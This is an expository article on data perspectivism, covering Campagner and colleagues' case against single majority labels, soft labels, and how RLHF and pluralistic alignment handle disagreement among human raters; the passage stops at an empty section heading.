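# Andrea Campagner's perspectivism and whose judgments AI should learn

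## What did Campagner and Cabitza argue against a single ground truth?

Perspectivism is a position in machine learning about what to do when people disagree about how to label training data. Many systems that sort things into categories, from hate-speech filters to diagnostic software, learn from examples that people have labelled by hand. When these people, called raters or annotators, label the same example differently, developers usually keep the most popular label and drop the others. Perspectivists hold that developers should collect the differing judgments and take them into account, because a rater who disagrees with the rest is not necessarily wrong. Other researchers have since extended the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models to give responses that people are likely to prefer.

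Andrea Campagner, a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, studies how models can learn from uncertain, vague or conflicting data, much of it medical. Campagner, Federico Cabitza, also of Milano-Bicocca, and Valerio Basile of the University of Turin made the general case for perspectivism at the 2023 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

### How several labels become one

In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and Basile divide the usual preparation of a dataset into four steps. Developers first collect the data, such as several thousand online comments. They then decide which labels raters may use, such as "abusive" and "acceptable". Experts or volunteers label the comments, ideally with several people labelling each one. Finally, the developers merge each comment's labels into one.

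The merged labels form the gold standard, which developers normally use as ground truth. They train the model on one part of it and score the model against another. A judgment lost in the merging is therefore missing from the test as well as the training data, so ignoring it doesn't lower the model's score.

Developers can remove disagreement without a vote by training raters more thoroughly in the labelling rules or having them discuss their answers until they agree. But according to Cabitza and colleagues, developers mostly just count votes, which is quick and cheap and requires nothing more from the raters. All these methods rest on the assumption that an outvoted rater is wrong because of bias, inexperience or poor instructions, and that a crowd is right more often than its individual members.

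Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty attacked that assumption in their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, which discusses seven "myths" of human annotation. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile credit them with identifying two fallacies and build their own argument on this work. The fallacies are that every example has exactly one correct interpretation, and that disagreement is bad and developers should always avoid or reduce it.

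Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) had already made the argument in a preprint of the same title, with a different list of authors. The preprint proposed what they called "data perspectivism" and drew the distinctions that the conference paper repeats. Basile was the first author, and Michael Fell, then at Turin, was the fourth. Fell's name is not on the 2023 paper, but he shared the position equally with the others when it first appeared.

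### Why raters disagree

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile accept that raters make errors, but they argue that error is only one of several causes of disagreement, and that a developer cannot tell from a vote count which cause was at work. A comment may be ambiguous, or may fit more than one category. A driving situation may allow several reasonable actions, so two people who label the right manoeuvre differently can both be right. A majority vote can also discard the best answers, because when a case is so hard that most raters misjudge it, the real experts are in the minority.

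The authors apply the argument to medicine, where readers may expect the facts to settle disagreements. They cite work by Mike Schaekermann and colleagues in which raters disagreed more than half the time when identifying Parkinson's disease, and structured group discussion did not fully remove the disagreement. Basile and colleagues add examples measured in kappa, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia, a restriction of blood flow, from recordings of brain activity.

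In their preprint, Campagner, Cabitza and two co-authors distrust the usual split between objective and subjective tasks, because in everyday use "subjective" tends to mean unreliable and "objective" reliable. They prefer to speak of an intersubjectivity spectrum, which runs from things that almost everyone labels alike to things on which agreement is low. A developer who knows where a task falls on the spectrum can better decide how much of the disagreement to preserve. However, in their scheme low agreement can result from an ambiguous item or from raters who lack the skill the item demands, and the agreement score alone can't show which.

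### Two studies of majority labels

If disagreement has all these sources, a majority label may represent few of the people who produced it. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile support this with two earlier studies that Campagner worked on. Their summaries of both studies differ from the original figures.

In the first study, *The unbearable (technical) unreliability of automated facial emotion recognition*, Cabitza, Campagner and Mattioli (2022) showed 198 students 30 close-up pictures of people in an online class. The students rated how strongly each face expressed seven basic emotions, from 1 (absent) to 5 (very intense). About half of the students first watched the silent 28-second video the pictures came from.

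To measure agreement the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, defined as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the raters and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. They calculated alpha in nine ways for each group, once per emotion and twice for the ratings taken together. The values ran from 0.32 to 0.66. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to discard data below 0.67 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data below 0.8.

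The 2023 paper describes this result as raters agreeing with the majority less than half the time, with an average alpha of 0.44. The original study doesn't report an average, although 0.44 is the median of the nine values for the students who did not see the video. More importantly, alpha does not measure how often people side with a majority. For instance, if two labels are equally common, an alpha of 0.44 means that any two raters agree 72% of the time, and a typical rater would side with the majority even more often.

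The study shows that people read faces inconsistently, but it is harder to say how much of that inconsistency reflects differences in perspective. Watching the video significantly raised agreement on six of the nine measures, so some of the disagreement came from missing information. In a separate experiment, 51 other students rated five of the pictures twice within the same questionnaire, and their agreement with their own earlier answers ranged from 0.41 to 0.76. Students who couldn't reproduce an answer a few pictures later were probably guessing, at least in part.

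In the other example, thirteen radiologists classified 427 knee scans as normal or abnormal. Cabitza and colleagues report an average alpha of .76, and no radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases. Here too the reported alpha is wrong, as the radiologists' chance-corrected agreement was about 0.63 and their raw agreement was 82%. Cabitza and colleagues conclude from the two examples that majority labels represented everyone poorly, or represented very few raters well. That is too strong for the radiologists, because with raw agreement at 82%, the average radiologist must have sided with the majority on more than four images in five.

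The scans better support a different complaint, that majorities can be wrong. The radiologists' majority gave the wrong answer in 61 cases, about 14%, when measured against the reference labels that came with the images. In 25 of those cases, at least ten of the 13 radiologists agreed on the error. Errors like these affect how far a model's published score can be trusted. The emotion study includes a rule of thumb that if a model appears to have accuracy *x*, and a share *g* of the ground truth is correct, the model's actual accuracy is roughly *x* × *g*. By this rule, a model that scores 95% on labels that are 86% correct would be right about 82% of the time.

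That calculation makes sense only if each item has a correct answer that the raters might miss. A knee is either damaged or sound, however the raters vote. There may be no such fact about whether a joke is insulting, and the objection to the majority label is then that it leaves people out. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile include both objections in perspectivism, but the objections call for different remedies. If the majority is wrong, there is reason to look for better raters or give the good ones more weight, whereas if it is unrepresentative, there is reason to keep the other raters' answers.

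### Weak and strong perspectivism

Suppose that five raters read an online comment. Three call it acceptable and two call it abusive.

A developer who follows weak perspectivism collects all five judgments and then reduces them to one label. This is more careful than asking a single person, and the developer may weight the votes by the raters' confidence or past accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues also count a meeting of experts as weakly perspectivist if everyone can speak before the group settles on an answer. But with a plain majority vote, the comment enters the dataset as "acceptable", the model is trained to give it a probability of 0 of being abusive, and the dataset doesn't record the two dissenting votes.

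A three-to-two split is also weak evidence of a majority view, because five people choosing between two labels by tossing a coin would always produce a majority at least that large. For questions with two possible answers, the authors suggest at least 12 raters, so that a statistically significant majority has a chance to emerge.

Strong perspectivism means keeping the separate judgments while training the model, or while testing it. The easiest way is to enter the comment five times in the training data, three times as acceptable and twice as abusive. The same information fits into a soft label, a distribution over the labels, here 0.4 for abusive and 0.6 for acceptable. Under the logarithmic loss that is standard for such tasks, the model's penalty for assigning the comment a probability *p* of being abusive is then

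−0.4 log *p* − 0.6 log(1 − *p*)

which is smallest at *p* = 0.4. With the majority label the penalty is −log(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 0. The model has learned in the one case that the comment divides people and in the other that it is harmless.

The soft label helps only if somebody uses the 0.4, for example by sending divisive comments to a human moderator. A moderation system that deletes comments at a probability of 0.5 or more would keep this comment with either kind of label.

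A soft label also records the size of the minority but not who was in it. If the same two of five raters object to every comment of a certain kind, the pattern can be seen in their individual answers but not in the percentages. Basile has used individual labels to group the raters of hate-speech datasets by how similarly they judged. The groups gave clues to the raters' social and demographic backgrounds, which are usually unknown when the labels come from an anonymous crowd.

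### Campagner's method for learning from several raters

Campagner worked on the technical side of the problem before the general argument appeared. Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza (2020), in *As if sand were stone*, called the full set of annotations the "diamond standard" to distinguish it from the gold standard that developers usually derive from it. Campagner, Ciucci and colleagues (2021), in *Ground truthing from multi-rater labeling with three-way decision and possibility theory*, then developed ways for a model to learn from such data.

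The obstacle is that ordinary training expects one label per item. A learning algorithm looks for the model *h* with the smallest average loss over *n* examples,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*yᵢ*, *h*(*xᵢ*))

where *xᵢ* is an item, *h*(*xᵢ*) is the model's prediction and *yᵢ* is the label. Five raters supply five values of *y*. The way out is to let *y* be imprecise. Campagner, in *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference*, a doctoral thesis that includes the 2021 article, gives the example of someone who has to name the animal in a badly lit or partly blocked photograph. That person may be able to narrow the answer down without settling it, and the label can take the form of a set of candidates or a distribution over them.

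The method therefore first converts the raters' answers into a single target for each item, a step Campagner and colleagues call a reduction. They propose three reductions, and applying simple conversion rules to the comment with five raters can illustrate them.

- Probability theory gives each label its share of the votes, 0.6 for acceptable and 0.4 for abusive. The shares add up to 1, so a gain for one label is a loss for the other.
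- Possibility theory grades each label from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (fully possible). At least one label must reach 1, and the grades need not add up to anything in particular. A common conversion divides every share by the largest one, so that "acceptable" gets 0.6/0.6 = 1 and "abusive" gets 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The majority's answer is fully possible, and the minority's remains a serious candidate.
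- Three-way decision adds a third option, suspending judgment, to the usual two of accepting and rejecting. If the developer demands four votes out of five, a four-to-one split fixes the label. Three to two does not, and both labels stay in play.

The thesis then describes how to learn from imprecise labels with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions the system combines. The ensemble is built on pseudo-labels, provisional ordinary labels that stand in for the imprecise ones so that standard algorithms can work with them. Campagner applied this approach to medical problems, including one in which expert opinions conflicted. The thesis also allows the model's output to be imprecise. A cautious model may return several candidate labels when the evidence does not single one out, which signals to a doctor that the case needs more information.

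Campagner and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on real medical data and synthetic data. They examined how the number of raters, their expertise and their agreement affected the resulting models, and found that the quality of the ground truth strongly affected performance. Their algorithms handled uncertainty in the ground truth better than the leading alternatives.

This is good evidence that discarding disagreement can reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence about minorities, because a reduction records that an item is in doubt but not who doubted it. The 2023 paper takes "perspective reduction", its term for the weak, label-merging procedure, from the 2021 article, but it also lists that article's ensemble among the methods for training models in perspectivist settings. The thesis, too, treats imprecision as incomplete knowledge, as when a photograph shows a definite animal that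 the rater cannot quite make out. A developer could use the same mathematics where no definite answer exists, but 0.67 would then describe how divided people are, not how close they have come to the truth.

### What the authors concede

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile acknowledge that their approach needs several raters for every item, which takes money and time and may be impractical in medicine or for large datasets. At 12 raters each, 10,000 comments require 120,000 judgments. They also note that the approach fits badly with standard learning algorithms, so developers may have to build special methods.

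The remaining drawback is the most awkward: without a single reference answer, it is harder to validate the approach. The authors accept that majority labels can sometimes serve as the benchmark, but not where the task is strongly subjective or ambiguous. Another option, which they trace partly to Campagner's 2021 work, is to score a model only on items where the raters' majority was overwhelming. That gives a firm number but leaves out the contested items, which were the reason for keeping the separate judgments.

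They also acknowledge that some of the practices they recommend still need sound evaluation, and they leave open how a model could tell a real difference of viewpoint from carelessness. Some of the recommendations are nonetheless easy to adopt. Raters should be able to choose several labels or "none of these", and to state how confident they are. Developers should recruit people who differ in culture and expertise, and publish how many raters they used, what incentives they offered and which answers they threw out. Another recommendation is to look for the "largest coherent minorities", meaning majorities within groups of raters who tend to agree with one another.

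The paper ends with the question "whose opinion is the model relying on in its prediction?" The authors observe that a small number of raters supply the judgments that the finished system presents to countless users and decision makers. They consider perspectivism fairer to minority opinions. But they do not say which opinions should prevail when a system has to act on one, and keeping the judgments separate does not decide that.

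### What Campagner has and has not said

The 2023 paper is about supervised classification, in which a model learns to assign items to categories. It does not cover RLHF. Campagner's *Curriculum Vitae* includes a 2022 conference session on data perspectivism that Campagner organised, but its publication list, which runs into 2026, has no title on RLHF or AI alignment. The recent publications are mostly about clinical prediction, uncertainty and how AI advice influences human decisions. The papers may discuss more than their titles show, but these sources give no basis for crediting Campagner with a view on how language models should learn from human preferences.

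Cabitza has moved somewhat closer to that subject. The NLPerspectives *Programme*, for a 2026 workshop on perspectivism in language technology, summarizes an invited talk in which Cabitza describes both predictive and generative AI as inherently plural, because both depend on data that many people produced in many different situations. Cabitza proposes asking experts how confident they are and how difficult they find each case, and asking future users which errors they could tolerate and when they would rather not use AI at all. These proposals stay close to the earlier work with Campagner, and the worked example is still medical diagnosis. The extension to generative AI is Cabitza's alone.

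## How have others applied the argument to RLHF and pluralistic alignment?

Other researchers have applied perspectivism to language models. Some cite Campagner's papers with Cabitza and Basile, while others came to similar views independently.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite the 2023 paper by Cabitza and colleagues as an overview of the field and call the whole movement the "perspectivist turn", a phrase from that paper's title. However, they credit the phrase to "Basile et al. (2021)", which their reference list identifies as *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*. Basile and Fell are among that article's eight authors, but Campagner and Cabitza are not. A citation of "Basile et al. (2021)" therefore doesn't by itself show that someone is drawing on Campagner.

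*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) and *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) cite the 2023 paper for the idea that disagreement carries information. Both are about predicting how individual raters label texts. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to RLHF because it borrows the training methods, though it uses them to label tweets rather than to reply to users. Each of several AI agents learns to label tweets as one cluster of like-minded raters does, and the reward balances how closely each agent matches its cluster against the accuracy of the agents' majority.

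The work most relevant to chatbots developed separately from Campagner's. Neither *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) nor *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites anything by Basile, Cabitza or Campagner. The second paper credits Aroyo and Welty, who criticized the assumption that each item has a single correct label. Cabitza and colleagues also built on their work.

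### How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three steps of RLHF mathematically. First, raters read a prompt with two possible responses and choose the one they prefer. Developers then pool these choices and fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

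The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where *r* is the reward. This is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a larger gap means a more lopsided choice.

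Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. The formula yields 0.6 when the gap between the rewards is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. In the last step, developers look for the model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the response probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

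If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, the odds of A after training are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 the trained model picks A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model picks A about 98% of the time.

The fitted reward model still reflects the minority's 40%, much as a soft label would, but optimisation then nearly eliminates it, even though nobody has taken a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can cause a large shift in behaviour.

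The reward model also loses the distinction between disagreement and indecision, and no value of β can restore it. The 60/40 split might come from two opposed groups, one that always prefers A and one that always prefers B, or from undecided people who each choose A six times out of ten. Both populations produce the same comparisons and the same reward. But a model that nearly always answers A would fail the same 40% of people every time in the first case and nobody consistently in the second.

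In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. In their illustration with a majority and a minority group, the trained model follows the majority and ignores the minority completely. In the example above, this happens at β = 0.1 but not at β = 1, where the model still gives the minority's answer 40% of the time.

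The "max-min" alternative judges a model by how well it serves the worst-off group. Sorensen and colleagues place this goal at one end of a family of welfare functions, with the ordinary average at the other. Suppose response A is worth 1 to six people in ten and 0.1 to the other four, while a compromise is worth 0.5 to everyone. A has the higher average, 0.64 against 0.5, but max-min selects the compromise because the worst-off people get 0.5 from it and only 0.1 from A. To apply the rule, developers need to estimate what each person or group wants, which they can't do from anonymous pooled comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues warn that estimating individual preferences precisely may take a lot of data.

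### Why pooled feedback is not simply majority rule

With only two responses, the majority's favourite always gets the higher reward, but adding a third response can change that. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
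|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the other two options by a majority, but B has the highest average win rate, so B wins under the Borda rule. If raters see every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model also ranks B first.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward. In this example, setting A's reward at 0 gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The formula then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do, because no three rewards can reproduce all three pairwise results. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the trained model would answer B about 95% of the time.

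The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Real reward models learn from sparse data and must generalise to responses that nobody has rated, so their rankings may differ from the Borda ranking.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward. This amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, and A comes first. The choice between merging the judgments and keeping them separate, which Cabitza and colleagues discuss for classification, can therefore decide which answer a chatbot learns to give. In this example, keeping every comparison gives the 40% their first choice and the majority its second.

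This protection for the minority is fragile because B wins only if C is among the candidates. Without C, A leads again. C might be just a clumsier wording of B, since everyone prefers B to C and the same 40% of raters prefer both to A. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-copies a particular hazard for language models, which readily generate many versions of one answer. The number of versions can then affect the rewards even though nobody's opinion has changed.

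The Borda rule also favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that divide them, which critics say rewards blandness. Fleisig and colleagues are more hopeful about compromise. If one rater wants a response that doesn't discriminate and another wants a concise one, they may disagree about the responses on offer, but a concise response that doesn't discriminate would satisfy both. This kind of compromise isn't possible when a classifier has to label a comment either "abusive" or "acceptable".

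### What a pluralistic model would do

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to represent or serve people with different values and preferences. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three versions of it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work available by October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate them by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are.

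- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, so the model would explain all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would follow that priority.
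- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over many runs, the model would give the three answers in the proportions 50, 30 and 20.

Each version of pluralism requires someone to make a choice. Under Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice can give a weak position the same standing as a strong one. Under steerable pluralism, someone must choose which perspectives to permit, and a broad label such as a nationality may produce a stereotype. Fleisig and colleagues make the related point that tailoring models to individual users could reinforce misinformation those users already believe. Distributional pluralism requires a reference population and reproduces that population's harmful opinions along with the rest. It suits simulated opinion surveys better than conversations, where a user who asks once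 would receive a single opinion chosen at random.

RLHF can work against the distributional goal, as the example with β = 0.1 shows. Sorensen and colleagues found early signs of this in models that are now several generations old. They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with those of human populations, using Jensen–Shannon distance, on which 0 means identical distributions. On opinion questions, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and US respondents rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it, but for OpenAI's GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3 moved closer to the human answers. The aligned models had undergone different kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

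RLHF can also make a model more pluralistic if the reward favours pluralism. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Son and Bogunovic used it to train a single small model towards Overton pluralism. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their views.

Wu and Bodhwani treat perspectivism as a matter of data and evaluation, and pluralistic alignment as a matter of what a language model should do with differing judgments. They consider the two complementary because perspectivist data can supply the evidence that a pluralistic model needs. They credit perspectivism to other researchers and do not cite Campagner.

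The distinction is useful because either can exist without the other. A developer may store every rater's answer and still build a chatbot that gives everyone the same reply. A chatbot may also list five viewpoints that no rater expressed. However, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) discuss pluralism and perspectivism together in *PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark of arguments on controversial topics, as qualities that alignment training may erode.

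Wu and Bodhwani add that calling a model pluralistic means little without specifying whose judgments count. They imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50%, but misrepresents each group by 60 percentage points. Of the 70 works in their survey, 29 specified both a pluralistic goal and an identifiable human population. Some of these works covered more than one combination of goal and population, giving 38 combinations: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and four Overton. None of the Overton studies examined which viewpoints a particular country or subgroup considered reasonable.

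### What merging does to human feedback

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested what developers lose when they keep only the most popular response. They selected 44 people in Malaysia from several ethnic groups, 20 of whom remained in the final data. A language model generated the prompts from topics that recurred in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and three language models each answered every prompt. For each prompt, three participants judged each response separately as acceptable or not, so they could accept all three or none. They also gave a short reason for each judgment. The final dataset had 107 prompts and 963 ratings.

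On 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three responses each had the support of two or more participants. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses "hidden consensus", because a rule that keeps one winner would discard them. The response in position A had majority support on 79 prompts and the one in position C on 73, but A won on 57 prompts and C on only 14. Part of the gap in wins depends on how the researchers broke ties, as 44 prompts had no unique winner.

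Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern, so the 79% is less striking than it looks. Participants often found more than one response good enough, but the 79% is not evidence that the extra responses expressed distinct cultural viewpoints.

The written reasons are better evidence of that. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office norms. Even so, choosing the pragmatic response gave none of them an answer they had rejected. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model either, and a Bradley–Terry model would have given the runner-up a lower score without discarding it.

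Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses to gender-related prompts. They rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, producing 27,375 ratings. The researchers then trained seven language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time.

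In one experiment, the researchers varied who gave the feedback and kept the number of ratings equal. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters'. In each comparison, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the better-scoring models. But raters within each group also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within each group, far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

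Another experiment used everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how it handled disagreement between raters. The table shows how much the models' toxicity changed from before this training.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

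Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. But averaging, a weakly perspectivist method because it produces a single label, did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment therefore gives a reason to avoid majority votes but little reason to keep the judgments separate. Majority voting may have done worse because it discards how strongly people feel. In a further test, five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for two-point ratings of the same responses.

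The poor result for unanimous items may simply be due to a lack of training data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the items, so only about one in seven was left to train on.

Toxicity is also an indirect test of pluralism. GPT-4o-mini scored every version of the model by the same standard, lower toxicity, and a model could meet that standard without reflecting the outvoted raters' views.

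## Do models trained on separate judgments represent minorities better?

Perspectivists often argue that keeping judgments separate protects minorities, but "minority" can mean three things in a dataset. It can mean the outvoted raters on a single item, such as the two out of five who call a comment abusive. It can mean a set of raters who repeatedly agree with one another against everyone else. Or it can mean a demographic group, such as a religious community, whose members may or may not judge comments alike.

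A method can help one of these minorities without helping the others. Nearly every rater is sometimes outvoted, so a model that reflects the outvoted labels doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's lasting point of view. Still, some raters are outvoted far more often than others. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compares each rater's labels with the majority's. When the raters judged whether texts expressed disgust, kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters. Those 27 may share an idea of what counts as expressing disgust, or each may have been careless in a different way. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much the 27 agree with one another.

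### The "largest coherent minorities"

Cabitza and colleagues had such groups in mind when they suggested looking for the "largest coherent minorities", whose members may agree only on particular parts of a dataset. Suppose twelve people label jokes as insulting or harmless. Seven of them nearly always agree with one another, and the other five nearly always agree among themselves. When the two groups disagree, a majority vote picks the label chosen by the seven. A developer who followed the suggestion would record one label for each group, and might find that the same people divide differently over political comments. The 2023 paper makes the suggestion in one sentence, without citing a supporting study or explaining how to find the groups or decide which group's answer a system should use.

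In the closest test, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Majority Voting*) used an algorithm to cluster raters by how often each pair agreed on the items both had labelled, then took a majority vote within each cluster. For example, the algorithm sorted eleven people who had labelled Nigerian Pidgin texts into clusters of three, three and five. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, models trained on the clusters' labels classified texts better than models trained on the majority labels of all raters or on each rater's labels separately.

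However, Belay and colleagues scored the models against the overall majority's labels. The gain is in an average score, so a model could achieve it while getting worse at predicting the smallest cluster's labels. The clusters also cover whole datasets, whereas Cabitza and colleagues wanted groups that could change from one part of a dataset to another, so their 2023 suggestion remains untested in its original form. And many of the Pidgin texts may have had only three raters, the minimum, which is an average of one per cluster, so a cluster's "majority" on those texts is often one person.

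### What each method keeps and loses

Soft labels record what share of raters were in the minority on each item, but not who they were. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, points out that a 60/40 split between Democrats and Republicans looks the same as a 60/40 split between young and old. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) notes that when raters have only two labels to choose from, the distribution can express at most two "voices" per item, however many groups took part.

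A model can instead predict each rater's answer separately. In the simplest version, all raters share a network that processes the text, and each has a separate output layer, called a head. Another version represents each rater by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learns from that person's answers. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, write this as

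P(rater *j* gives item *i* the label *y*) = softmax(φ(*hᵢ*, *eⱼ*))

where *hᵢ* represents the text, *eⱼ* represents the rater, φ is a learned function that combines them, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. This keeps the patterns in each person's answers, which soft labels lose.

The drawback is that many raters supply very little data. Belay and colleagues mention a hate-speech dataset with over 8,000 raters, and an emotion dataset in which individuals labelled from 3 to 4,800 texts. Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models use "partial pooling", which treats raters as different but related and uses other people's records to fill gaps in one person's. That should work best for people who resemble many other raters. The developer also still needs a rule for turning the predictions for each rater into one decision.

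The third method uses a rater's group membership to make predictions. Jury learning, which Xu and Jurgens describe, combines this with the second method. The model predicts individual votes from the text, the rater and the rater's demographic group, and the developer chooses the jury. This is a form of steerable pluralism, since someone can ask for a particular group's judgment. But it requires personal information that most datasets lack, and when a group has few raters, the predictions may amount to stereotypes.

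### Do the models predict dissenting raters?

The broadest recent test, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and had them predict individual ratings held back from training. It gave each rater a disagreement score, which is the share of other raters who chose a different rating, averaged over the texts that person rated. It also recorded how many of the texts each person had rated.

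To separate the two effects, they fitted a regression, which can be written in simplified form as

error = baseline + 0.025 × disagreement + 0.001 × missing ratings

The baseline is specific to each algorithm and dataset, and the other two terms are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average. The full version also corrects for the number of test ratings per person. The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the rating range, so on a scale from 1 to 5, each additional standard deviation of disagreement adds about 0.4 to the mean squared error. The effect of disagreement was highly significant, and leaving out any one family of algorithms made little difference. The effect of missing ratings could easily have been due to chance.

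Even models built to predict individuals do worse on people with unusual opinions, and the amount of data each person supplied doesn't explain it. However, a member of a coherent minority can get the same disagreement score as someone who answers at random, and no algorithm could predict random answers. The researchers also didn't test whether a model trained on majority labels would have done even worse on dissenters, so training on separate judgments may have helped them without closing the gap.

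The researchers advise dataset creators who want high performance to write guidelines that increase agreement. This advice is awkward for a perspectivist, because following it could improve the score by leaving fewer dissenting judgments to predict.

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared the methods directly. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate head for each of 106 raters. The test set included 950 posts on which the raters disagreed.

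| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Matches the majority on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Matches an outvoted rater on disputed posts | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise the drop in accuracy on disputed posts. Accuracy here means agreement with the majority, so a model that sided with outvoted raters more often would score lower. The third row is more relevant to minorities. Keeping the judgments separate raised agreement with outvoted raters by less than two percentage points, or about 16 posts, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. Even the 30% is hard to interpret, because a perfect predictor of the majority would never match the outvoted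 rater. Much of this "minority alignment" is therefore error in predicting the majority.

The evaluation also did little to test what the separate heads had learned. To get a single answer, Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the predictions of all 106 heads, which merges the judgments again. They acknowledge that this can hide minority views, and they didn't report how well each head predicted its own rater. The clearest gain, shown in the last row, is that the model was less confident when it was wrong, which could help a moderation system decide which posts to send to a person.

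### Gains in average scores

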